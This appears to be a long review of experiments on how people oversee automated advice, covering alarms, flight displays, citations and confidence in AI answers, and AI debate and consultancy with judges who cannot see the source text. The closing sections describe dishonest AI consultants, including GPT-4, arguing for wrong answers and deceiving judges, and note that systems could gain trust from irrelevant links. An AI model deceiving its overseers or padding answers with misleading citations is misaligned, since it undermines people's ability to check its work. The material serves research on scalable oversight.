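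In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students a blurry image of nine digits for one second, along with a system's verdict on whether it contained a 3 ("target" or "no target"). Students could give up 2 points to see the image again before making a decision that would gain or lose them 10. Half were told the task represented cancer screening, and the others that it represented sorting two types of tissue. The cancer story increased checking, but mainly among students whose system was prone to false alarms. When the system's two verdicts were each right 80% of the time, students in both groups checked "no target" more often than "target". The story therefore can't fully explain the asymmetry, although the tissue task also involved searching for a 3, so "no target" may have seemed the riskier verdict there too.

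### More effort and more work

Most students kept cross-checking when it took more effort. In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues made 60 students inspect two readings instead of one, which lengthened a check from about eight seconds to 14. The students checked slightly less at all levels, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

A heavier workload had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the original eight-second check but also had to operate valves to replace coolant. Those whose alarms were right 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in this group ignored more than 90%. Students whose alarms were right 70% of the time followed most of them without checking. Checking remained the main response only at 30% and 50%, where the lights were a weaker guide to what to do.

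The workload also affected how often students checked green lights, which are advice to do nothing. In the second experiment, students almost never checked green lights that were right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of those that were right 93% of the time. With the extra task, they checked about 9% of the less accurate lights.

In practice, access to raw data helps only if staff have time to use it. A hospital that gives nurses the readings behind each alert, but no extra time, may get results closer to those of the fourth experiment than the second. The comparison between experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within them, because the researchers randomly assigned students to a predictive value but not to an experiment. However, the students in all four experiments were similar and did nearly the same task, and the differences in results were large.

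### Graded alarms

Designers can also put more information into the alarm itself. A likelihood alarm is a coarse form of calibrated confidence, with several levels such as yellow for a possible problem and red for a probable one.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students and the same kind of simulated plant. The students had no raw data. All three systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, but two of them divided the alerts into levels:

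| System | Alerts, with the share that were right | Alerts students responded to |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 68 red (43%) | 38 red |
| Two levels | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow |
| Three levels | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow |

Graded alarms helped students focus on the right alerts. Wrong decisions fell with each added level, mainly because students made fewer needless repairs. The averages in the table suggest about 22 needless repairs with the single-level alarm, 10 with two levels and 9 with three.

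The two-level alarm did not significantly reduce misses. With the single-level alarm, students ignored 30 alerts, about 13 of which would have been real. With two levels, they ignored 40 yellow alerts, about 12 of which would have been real. The colours had moved the cry-wolf effect to the yellow, low-probability alerts. Ignoring these was more often correct, but some low-probability alerts are still real emergencies.

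Students who had three alert levels almost completely ignored yellow, as if it were green. They may have effectively turned the system into a simple alarm with a stricter threshold, which the designers could have provided from the start. *Do we really need more stages?* compared both of these designs with a simple alarm that had a low threshold. With either one, people and machine together were better at distinguishing real problems from false ones. The strict alarm also led to the fewest misses overall, even though the system itself missed more problems. Presumably people took its alarms more seriously.

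Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, ran two studies of graded alarms in which operators could also check the raw data. When checking was made more demanding, graded alarms showed no benefit over simple ones, even though they would let operators follow red alerts and check yellow ones. Changing the proportions of the alert levels didn't affect performance either. Adding a confidence label to a system that already gives access to its evidence may therefore achieve little.

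### Showing the situation or the action

Some systems give the operator more information than an alarm does. A status display shows what is wrong, and a command display shows what to do. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two in 2001 with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine saw whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and nine also received instructions for dealing with it.

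Both aids improved the pilots' responses when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either aid did worse than pilots with none, and those with the command display did worst. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), describing these results in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, write that pilots often followed the wrong advice even though it contradicted what they could feel from the aircraft. Inaccurate information also did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

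In an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 56 engineering students used automated aids to manage faults in the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. One aid gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student approved. Students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. The researchers expected the more automated aids to produce more uncritical acceptance, but it occurred whatever the degree of automation. This weakens the case for having systems only describe a problem and leave the decision to people, because a wrong diagnosis can mislead people even without an instruction attached.

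In two earlier experiments of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked all the readings needed to verify it, and participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to skip checks. The 2012 paper also found that some people who opened the readings saw that they contradicted the aid but discounted them, while others looked at them without taking in what they showed. Access to evidence, and even a record that someone opened it, therefore doesn't guarantee a proper cross-check.

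### The Delft helicopter experiment

A status display still shows the software's conclusion about what is happening. A display can instead show the operator which actions are possible. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared this approach with direct advice in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots flew between waypoints, avoiding bad weather and keeping their routes short to save fuel.

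Each pilot used three displays. The plain display was a map showing the helicopter, the waypoints and the weather. The advisory display added a single recommended route. The third display highlighted every safe place to turn, with ellipses showing how much distance each turn would add, and left the pilot to choose.

The software behind the second and third displays had two deliberate limitations. It considered only routes with at most one turn between waypoints, and it ignored weather that appeared during the flight. The researchers created a situation to expose each limitation. In one, the shortest route had two turns and led through a gap between two weather areas. In the other, bad weather appeared on the map during the flight, and the software recommended a route straight through it. The table shows how many pilots chose the best route.

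| Display | Gap between weather areas | New bad weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| Recommended route | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| Possible routes | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

The differences in the gap situation were statistically significant. Those in the new-weather situation fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. No pilot followed the advice into bad weather, so they noticed the dangerous error. But half of those with the advisory display still passed the weather on the side the faulty route had taken, though that way was now longer.

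The possible-routes display did no better overall than the plain map, and pilots found it hard to learn and said it required too much work. The experiment is therefore better evidence against giving a single recommendation than for showing the options. The advisory display was useful when the software's assumptions held. On the first leg of one course, no pilot with this display overestimated how far the fuel would last, while three pilots did with each of the other displays.

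Pilots preferred the advisory display, even when new weather had made its advice wrong. Friesen and colleagues suggest that the pilots valued its convenience and may not have known they had missed a better route. A hospital or software company that chooses a display by asking users which they prefer could therefore pick the one that leads to the worst decisions.

All three displays showed the weather, so these pilots had the evidence they needed to spot the error. An overseer who received only the recommended route could not have spotted it.

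### Showing how the system reached its advice

If recommendations discourage people from looking at the evidence, showing which evidence the system used might help. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 193 participants in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). Each participant made 120 choices between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A program recommended one of the two. It gave both accurate information and the correct recommendation in either 65% or 90% of cases. In the other cases, it left out a factor such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculated its effect.

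All participants saw the program's final scores. Half also saw which factors it had included and how much each had changed the score, in effect a provenance display. They could find omissions, such as a missing thunderstorm, by comparing this with a map that showed all the factors.

The extra information helped people use good advice. Participants who had it accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged the accuracy of its information 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the others. They were also faster, taking 13.5 seconds per correct decision instead of 18. Participants without the extra information did worse on this measure when the program was less reliable, but reliability made no significant difference for those who had it.

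The extra information did much less to protect people from bad advice. Participants using the more reliable program rejected about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations whether or not they could see its workings (65% with the extra information, 67% with just the scores). Those who had the extra information but used the less reliable program rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues think that people examined the details less closely when the program was usually right, but they did not track where participants looked. Participants may also have read the details and misunderstood them.

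This is a problem for provenance displays in general. People are most likely to catch an error if they read the display every time, but a good track record gives them a reason to stop reading it.

### How far the results apply to present AI systems

Small samples can reveal large effects but can't measure them precisely. In the busiest alarm experiment, three of the 12 students with the least reliable alarms (25%) ignored nearly all of them, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 5% to 57%. The Delft totals of 16 count each of eight pilots twice, so they contain less information than totals from 16 separate pilots would.

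Using students as participants is a less serious limitation than it may seem, at least for the finding that people follow wrong advice, because the Delft pilots had an average of 1,500 flight hours and still followed poor recommendations. Field evidence also supports the cry-wolf effect. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) reports that false alarms led nurses to ignore the monitors. Some nurses changed the alarm thresholds or turned the alarms off, which the students in the Berlin experiments could not do.

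The simulators' simplicity matters more. The students could respond to an alarm with a click, while a nurse may have to leave another patient, so real staff may follow fewer alarms directly. The experiments also lasted a few hours at most, too short to show how people's checking changes over months of using a system that rarely fails.

None of these experiments tested a language model, whose advice differs from an alarm in ways that could change the results. The students knew their system's predictive value, and it stayed the same throughout a round. A search assistant may be right far more often on some topics than others, and an update can change its accuracy without the user knowing. Unlike a red light, it also gives reasons, which may persuade people to accept its advice.

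The most important difference may be how quickly and conclusively people can cross-check. The Berlin students could settle any doubt in 8 or 14 seconds because the readings were always correct and easy to interpret. Someone who opens a source behind an AI answer may need several minutes to find the relevant passage and may still be unsure what it implies. Manzey and colleagues left open how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people will bother with it.

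## Experiments on showing sources and confidence

A link under an AI answer lets readers check the answer. It may also make the answer look well supported to readers who never open the link. Researchers can separate these two effects by attaching irrelevant links.

### Trust in answers with irrelevant or broken links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested citations with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing and received answers of at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, each a bracketed number that revealed a web address when they hovered over it. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search on the answer. For others, the researchers picked addresses at random from earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant pages were found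 after ChatGPT had answered, so none of the citations was faithful in the sense of showing what the model had used.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that using random citations reduced that gain by 0.27. Answers with random citations were therefore rated about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. The researchers conclude that even random citations increase trust, but 0.13 points on a ten-point scale is a very small increase. Their analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them, so it overstates how precise the estimates are.

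Few participants can have noticed that their citations were random, because they pointed the mouse at a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). To account for the 0.27-point penalty alone, each of those answers would have had to lose nearly three points. But the answers with random citations that participants had checked still averaged 7.55. Some of the penalty probably reflects chance differences between the groups.

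People who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who were already doubtful may have checked more. Checking a random citation did not noticeably reduce trust in later answers, so participants either failed to recognise it as irrelevant or did not think it made the system less trustworthy.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans and an analysis plan registered in advance. For nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules, participants read answers taken from the AI summaries in Google's search results. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The effect is small but probably real, because when the researchers randomly reshuffled people between groups 500 times, a difference this large appeared in about 3% of the reshuffles.

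In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of 0.01. By this estimate, a bad link removed about a quarter of the trust that links had added, but the true effect may be zero. Most of the replacements were broken links, so the evidence on irrelevant ones is weaker. People might react more strongly if every link in an answer failed, rather than just one.

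One of Google's own answers contained a more serious error. The question was about government policies to fight inflation, but the answer included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links still raised participants' trust in that answer.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Trust ratings alone cannot show whether links help, because more trust is harmful when the answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how often people agreed with right and wrong answers. In this preregistered experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its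 answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

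People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding links to a bare answer increased agreement by six points when Theta was right and reduced it by ten when Theta was wrong. Links had a smaller effect when the answer already had an explanation.

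Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the tasks that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 opened one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any and about 20% for those who had no links. The people who chose to open links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain all of the difference.

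The 37% figure is still surprisingly low. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet nearly two-thirds of people who opened one still gave Theta's wrong answer. Opening a source therefore does not mean that someone has found or understood the relevant passage. Tasks in which people opened a link also took longer, at 2.1 minutes on average, compared with 1.1 minutes when they did not.

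Links also affected people who used them only as a sign of quality. In written comments, 29 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it gave no sources. This habit is as likely to make someone reject a right answer as a wrong one, and a system could exploit it by adding links of any kind.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When a wrong explanation contradicted itself, 70% of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83% when it was consistent. An overseer can look for contradictions even when all the evidence is hidden. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained one, and the researchers did not vary this experimentally, so those three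 questions may have differed in other ways that affected agreement.

More recent work has also found that people seldom open sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots. ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, yet they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Users were still mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

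### What raters reward

RLHF trains models on people's preferences, so it matters whether raters reward good citations or just more of them. *Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from users comparing answers from models that search the web. According to *SciArena* (2025), these users preferred answers with more references, even when the references were not properly attached to the claims they were meant to support.

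These votes are not a measure of accuracy, and *Search Arena* does not treat them as one. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%. The link between citations and votes is also only a correlation. Answers with more citations may have been better in other ways that users noticed.

Other raters judged citations more carefully. In *SciArena*, people compared answers to questions about scientific literature and clearly preferred those with relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

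Raters can spot a mismatch of this kind without opening any source. If they check only what is on the page, they can penalise a missing reference but not a real paper that fails to support the claim. Training on such ratings could therefore produce tidy reference lists without making the citations more correct. The theory of raters who see only part of the work describes the same problem, but none of these three studies trained a model on the votes to test whether it happens.

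### Evidence beside the claim

If people rarely open links, designers can put the evidence on the page itself. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people engaged more with sources when they could view the evidence there, for example by clicking a dropdown button, than when they had to follow a link.

The content of the display also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI-generated answers with known errors, along with either the full source document, passages picked from it by a search program, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well. People with the explanations also decided quickly, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate, particularly when the answers were long. With an explanation,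 the reader has to accept or reject another AI judgement instead of judging whether the source text supports the claim.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that readers can expand in stages. A reader can open an excerpt from the source in place, and then evidence from the works that the excerpt cites. In a laboratory study, people who used this design to revise AI-generated claims made substantially better revisions than people who used a chatbot that answers questions about papers, and the effort was about the same.

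When a claim comes from a calculation, there may be no passage to quote. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that shows how such a claim was calculated. In the paper's example, a chatbot analyses visits to an online shop and reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase between the shopping cart and the checkout. Pointing at the number shows that the system selected visits from mobile devices in South Africa, found that 67.3% of them added an item to the cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The reader sees the steps and results but not the records of individual visits.

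In one of their experiments, 90 people each rated ten claims, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average ratings were:

| Shown with the claim | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps and results | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The strong result in the last row may be due to the display, which also marked each wrong claim in red and highlighted the discrepancy. Participants could have given good ratings just by following the colours. A real system could add these marks only if it had already identified the wrong claims, in which case it could correct them.

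The code had no such marks, so it better shows the effect of access to the calculation alone. Showing the code raised ratings of right claims by 1.3 points and lowered ratings of wrong ones by 1.6. The average rating of wrong claims was still close to neutral, so many participants can't have been confident that they had found an error. This is understandable, since more than half of the group had little or no coding experience.

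One of the wrong claims shows what a provenance display can reveal without the data. The claim was that 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but the calculation never selected that age group. A careful reader can spot the missing step, but the steps would not show whether the shop had recorded its visitors' ages correctly.

### Judging an answer without the evidence

In most of these experiments, participants could inspect the evidence if they were willing to spend a few minutes. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) instead withheld a necessary fact from some participants. A model answered questions that each required information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, when asked which non-Swedish actress starred in a certain film, the model answered Alicia Vikander, who is Swedish. The paragraph about the film did not mention her nationality,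 so participants shown only that paragraph could spot the error only if they already knew it.

The researchers analysed data from 95 people, who each judged ten answers, seven of them right. Seeing the missing paragraph reduced people's agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%, while their agreement with right answers barely changed, from 89% to 88%. Highlighting the most important sentences gave no further benefit.

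People made the correct judgement 73% of the time without the paragraph and 77% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting every answer would have given 70%, the ceiling on blind review, so people without the paragraph did only slightly better than that. Their average confidence was still fairly high, at about 3.9 out of 5. One wrote that they had chosen "certain" because the AI was usually right, even though an article covered only one of the two games in the question.

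In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a photograph without seeing the photograph themselves, a situation that blind people face. In one example, the model said that a photo showed midday, citing a clock and the shadows. The explanation sounds plausible, but the correct answer was afternoon.

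The researchers gave participants a score for the quality of each explanation, calculated by multiplying its visual fidelity by its contrastiveness. To measure visual fidelity, one program turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a model that could see the image answered them. The fidelity score was the share of details that the model confirmed. To measure contrastiveness, another program estimated how well the explanation supported the chosen answer over the alternatives. The midday explanation scored 0.50 for fidelity and 0.57 for contrastiveness, partly because it never gave the time on the clock.

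Seeing this score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. In effect, another AI system did the cross-check for them. This could work for sensor data or private records if an independent system is allowed to read them, but the person would then depend on that system. In separate tests on photographs taken by blind people, the combined score did not reliably distinguish GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o was checking its own explanations in those tests, but that can't fully explain the failure, because it also checked its own explanations on two other sets of images, where the scores worked.

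Another approach is to compare several answers. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) tested this with blind and low-vision people, some of whom already compare descriptions from different tools. Participants who were shown how multiple AI descriptions of an image varied were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims than when they were given a single description. They also considered the descriptions less reliable overall, which may cause them to doubt some accurate ones. If all the descriptions contain the same mistake, comparing them will make the mistake seem more believable.

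### Confidence that changes from case to case

A confidence figure, unlike a link, can help people who don't open any sources. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such figures on in-flight icing, a problem Sarter had studied earlier with status and command displays. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network-based aid to help them detect and handle ice. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw continual updates on its confidence.

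The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The theory of blind review would predict this, since the pilots could use the changing figure to judge when to be suspicious. But they also had another source of information, because they could see whether their response was working. And 15 pilots in each group is too few to measure the size of the benefit precisely.

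The calibration theorem shows that confidence that is accurate on average can still fit badly with what a person already knows. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested whether this matters to real people. The study recruited 703 participants for a card game, 302 of them only to provide data for recalibrating the AI.

In each of 24 rounds, the game draws a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player sees 21 cards from the pile, guesses the colour of the drawn card and states how confident they are that it is red. The AI then gives its probability that the card is red, and the player can change their guess. The player wins a point for a right guess and loses a point for a wrong one.

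The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. It gave each probability to two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the figure implied and one with fewer, so that the average matched the figure. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the poorly aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards from piles that were redder than the AI's figure and too many from piles that were less red. This pushed their confidence in the wrong direction among piles with the same AI figure. Two other groups saw either a fair sample or one that exaggerated the pile's true difference from the AI's figure.

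When their first guess was not the best one available, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the poorly aligned group. However, the researchers changed the alignment by changing the players' own evidence. They compared good and poor first guesses separately to allow for this, but the better-aligned players may still have had more useful cards in mind when they reconsidered.

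A fourth group provides a cleaner test. These players saw the same kind of misleading cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers recalibrated the AI's figure separately for four levels of player confidence. They set it to the average share of red cards in similar games played by the people recruited for the recalibration. Recalibrating reduced the average alignment error by about two-thirds. Players made the best final guess about two percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been good or poor, but the evidence was strong for good first guesses and weak for poor ones.

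Recalibration can therefore help, but in this game it took data from hundreds of other players to gain two points. The game may also have left little room for improvement. The theorem limits how well a rational player can do, and that limit was nearly the same in all the groups. The groups differed in how close their players came to it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from more data and finer levels of confidence.

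### Words, colours and numbers

Language models can express doubt in words, highlight uncertain passages or state a probability. Kim and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the first two methods and conclude that only some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on a model appropriately.

Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting in their large experiment. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked statements for which it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered average trust by 0.16 points, even though half of the highlighted answers, on average, used both colours. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both colours. Highlighting also reduced the time people spent on each page by about five seconds, whereas links increased it by about six. The colours may have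 made people feel less need to read closely.

Highlighting may still have worked. Lower trust is appropriate if people doubt the orange statements and still believe the green ones, but participants rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they did. A designer who kept only the features that raise trust would keep links, even broken ones, and drop honest warnings.

Words may be easier to use than scores in some cases. When He and colleagues described the quality of an explanation in words instead of a number, participants' accuracy improved further. Readers can learn what is wrong with an explanation from a description, but not from a number like 0.29, the combined score for the midday example. But numbers are easier to test against outcomes, so a developer could calibrate a score first and then turn it into a description.

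People form an impression of confidence even if the model states none. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in their final answers from 1 to 7. When Theta gave an explanation without links, their ratings averaged 5.26 if Theta was right and 5.47 if it was wrong, while their accuracy was 78% and 17%. The explanations had made people more confident in both cases, so a fluent answer can leave users just as sure when the model is wrong. The unusually hard questions exaggerate this gap, but it shows why a model's uncertainty is of little use unless it is shown in a way readers notice.

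### Comparing links with confidence

A useful aid makes people accept more right advice or less wrong advice, without an equal loss on the other measure. The table applies this test to the experiments where it is possible. In the card game, the closest equivalents to accepting right and wrong advice are correcting a poor first guess and abandoning a good one, respectively.

| Aid | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Access to the evidence |
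|---|---|---|---|
| Links added to a bare answer | +6 points | −10 points | Open to anyone who clicked |
| Links added to an explained answer | +2 points | −6 points | Open to anyone who clicked |
| Missing Wikipedia paragraph added | −1 point | −14 points | Hidden until the paragraph appeared |
| AI confidence recalibrated to the player | About +2 points | About −2 points | 44 of 65 cards hidden |

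Showing links and paragraphs mainly helped people reject wrong answers. Showing confidence had smaller effects, but the comparison is unfair because links were tested against no links, whereas the card game tested a recalibrated figure against one that was already calibrated. The experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky with Wikipedia statements is a better guide to the benefit of a calibrated figure, which added about three points of overall accuracy.

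Li and Aral tested links and highlighted uncertainty on the same questions, but they measured trust, not how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The best evidence for links therefore comes from trivia questions, and the best for confidence from simulators and games. A hospital or software company can't tell from these results whether links or confidence would help its staff more.

The experiments also differ in whether they hid the evidence or just made it tedious to check. Participants in the studies by Ding, by Li and Aral, and by Kim could follow links, and the people given the full document in *To Believe or Not To Believe* could read all of it. People judging images they could not see and people without the second Wikipedia paragraph had no access to the evidence, and the card players had only partial access. Only these experiments come close to the position of a nurse without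 the sensor readings or an engineer who is not allowed to open private email.

A link loses its main benefit when the overseer can't open the record it points to. It could still make the recommendation look better supported, as the broken links did in Li and Aral's experiment. A confidence figure or a check by an independent system avoids this problem if it has a good track record.

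## Experiments with judges who cannot read the source text

If an overseer can't read the evidence, a second adviser who can might point out what the first one left out. Researchers have tested this idea with long stories. The advisers read a story, and a judge who hasn't read it must choose between two answers to a question about the plot. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single adviser, who may be wrong or dishonest, argues for one answer. The judge sees only the arguments and verified quotes, which a program has matched word for word to the story.

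### How the experiments work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading tests on long texts. They chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story. Each remaining question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

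The judge begins a debate by stating a probability for each answer. The two debaters write opening statements at the same time and then take turns. Each turn can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotes. After each round the judge, who can ask questions, revises the probabilities and decides whether to continue. A consultant gets twice as much space, so the judge can receive the same amount of text per round in both formats. The researchers assigned the consultant to argue for the right answer half of the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time.

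The judge's score follows a proper scoring rule. It is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge assigns to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is 90% sure of an answer scores −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong.

Using fiction keeps judges' prior knowledge out of the results. If the questions were about real history, a judge might already know the answer, and the researchers couldn't tell what the debate had contributed. Few people know the plot of an obscure mid-20th-century science fiction story. In 91% of the debates, the judge started close to undecided, with probabilities between 45% and 55%.

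Withholding the stories from AI judges may not keep them from knowing the contents, because the stories are freely available online and may be in the models' training data. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by giving AI judges the questions with no help. The judges were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

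In two earlier experiments that Michael and colleagues describe, judges could read the passage for 90 seconds, and debate didn't help them. Those judges may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters' short extracts. The debates also ended after one or two turns, so the debaters had little need to defend their claims against criticism.

### Debate compared with consultancy

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both advisers and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. These are the results with human advisers:

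| Measure | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose the right answer | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed in quotes | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 11 points | 17 points |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Judges therefore did well with very little of the text. The average story had 27,700 characters, so 3.5% is about 970 characters, roughly a long paragraph. The researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would have matched only about 92.5% of the official answers, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

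Debate had a ten-point advantage, but with 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers also added consultancy four months after they started collecting debates, so the mix of participants changed. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the result only just remained statistically significant.

Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. The average consultancy score was worse than −1, the score a judge could get by refusing to take a side, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds.

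Judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, but they were still overconfident when nearly certain, and those who finished a debate at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in debates and too confident in consultancies.

The researchers read every session that ended in a wrong answer and recorded the causes, often more than one per session. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. These percentages are rough because the accuracy figures imply only about 25 mistakes in each set-up. They still suggest that more skilled advisers would affect the two set-ups differently, since a better honest debater would find the missing evidence, while a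 better dishonest consultant would hide more of it.

Judges were also at fault. In 38% of the mistaken debates, they overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third of them, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not answer their final reasoning. Requiring one more round in these situations would be an easy remedy.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when the adviser was GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text per round as the human advisers and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. This may be because a clumsy lie is stronger evidence than an honest argument that still leaves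 some doubt.

### What a verified quote leaves out

The quote checker that Khan and colleagues used looks for an exact match between the quote and the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. A match guarantees that the quoted words appear in the story in that order, but the judge can't tell from it who is speaking, whether the speaker is telling the truth, or what the next line says. Because the checker ignores punctuation, it would even accept a question that an adviser had turned into a statement.

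Two of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues published concern *The Cool War*, a story in which a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm. The judge has to say why he does this. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans.

In the consultancy, the adviser argued for the wrong answer and relied on a verified line in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." Pashkov does say this in the story, but he is a trickster speaking to people he is about to frame, so the quote doesn't prove that he meant it.

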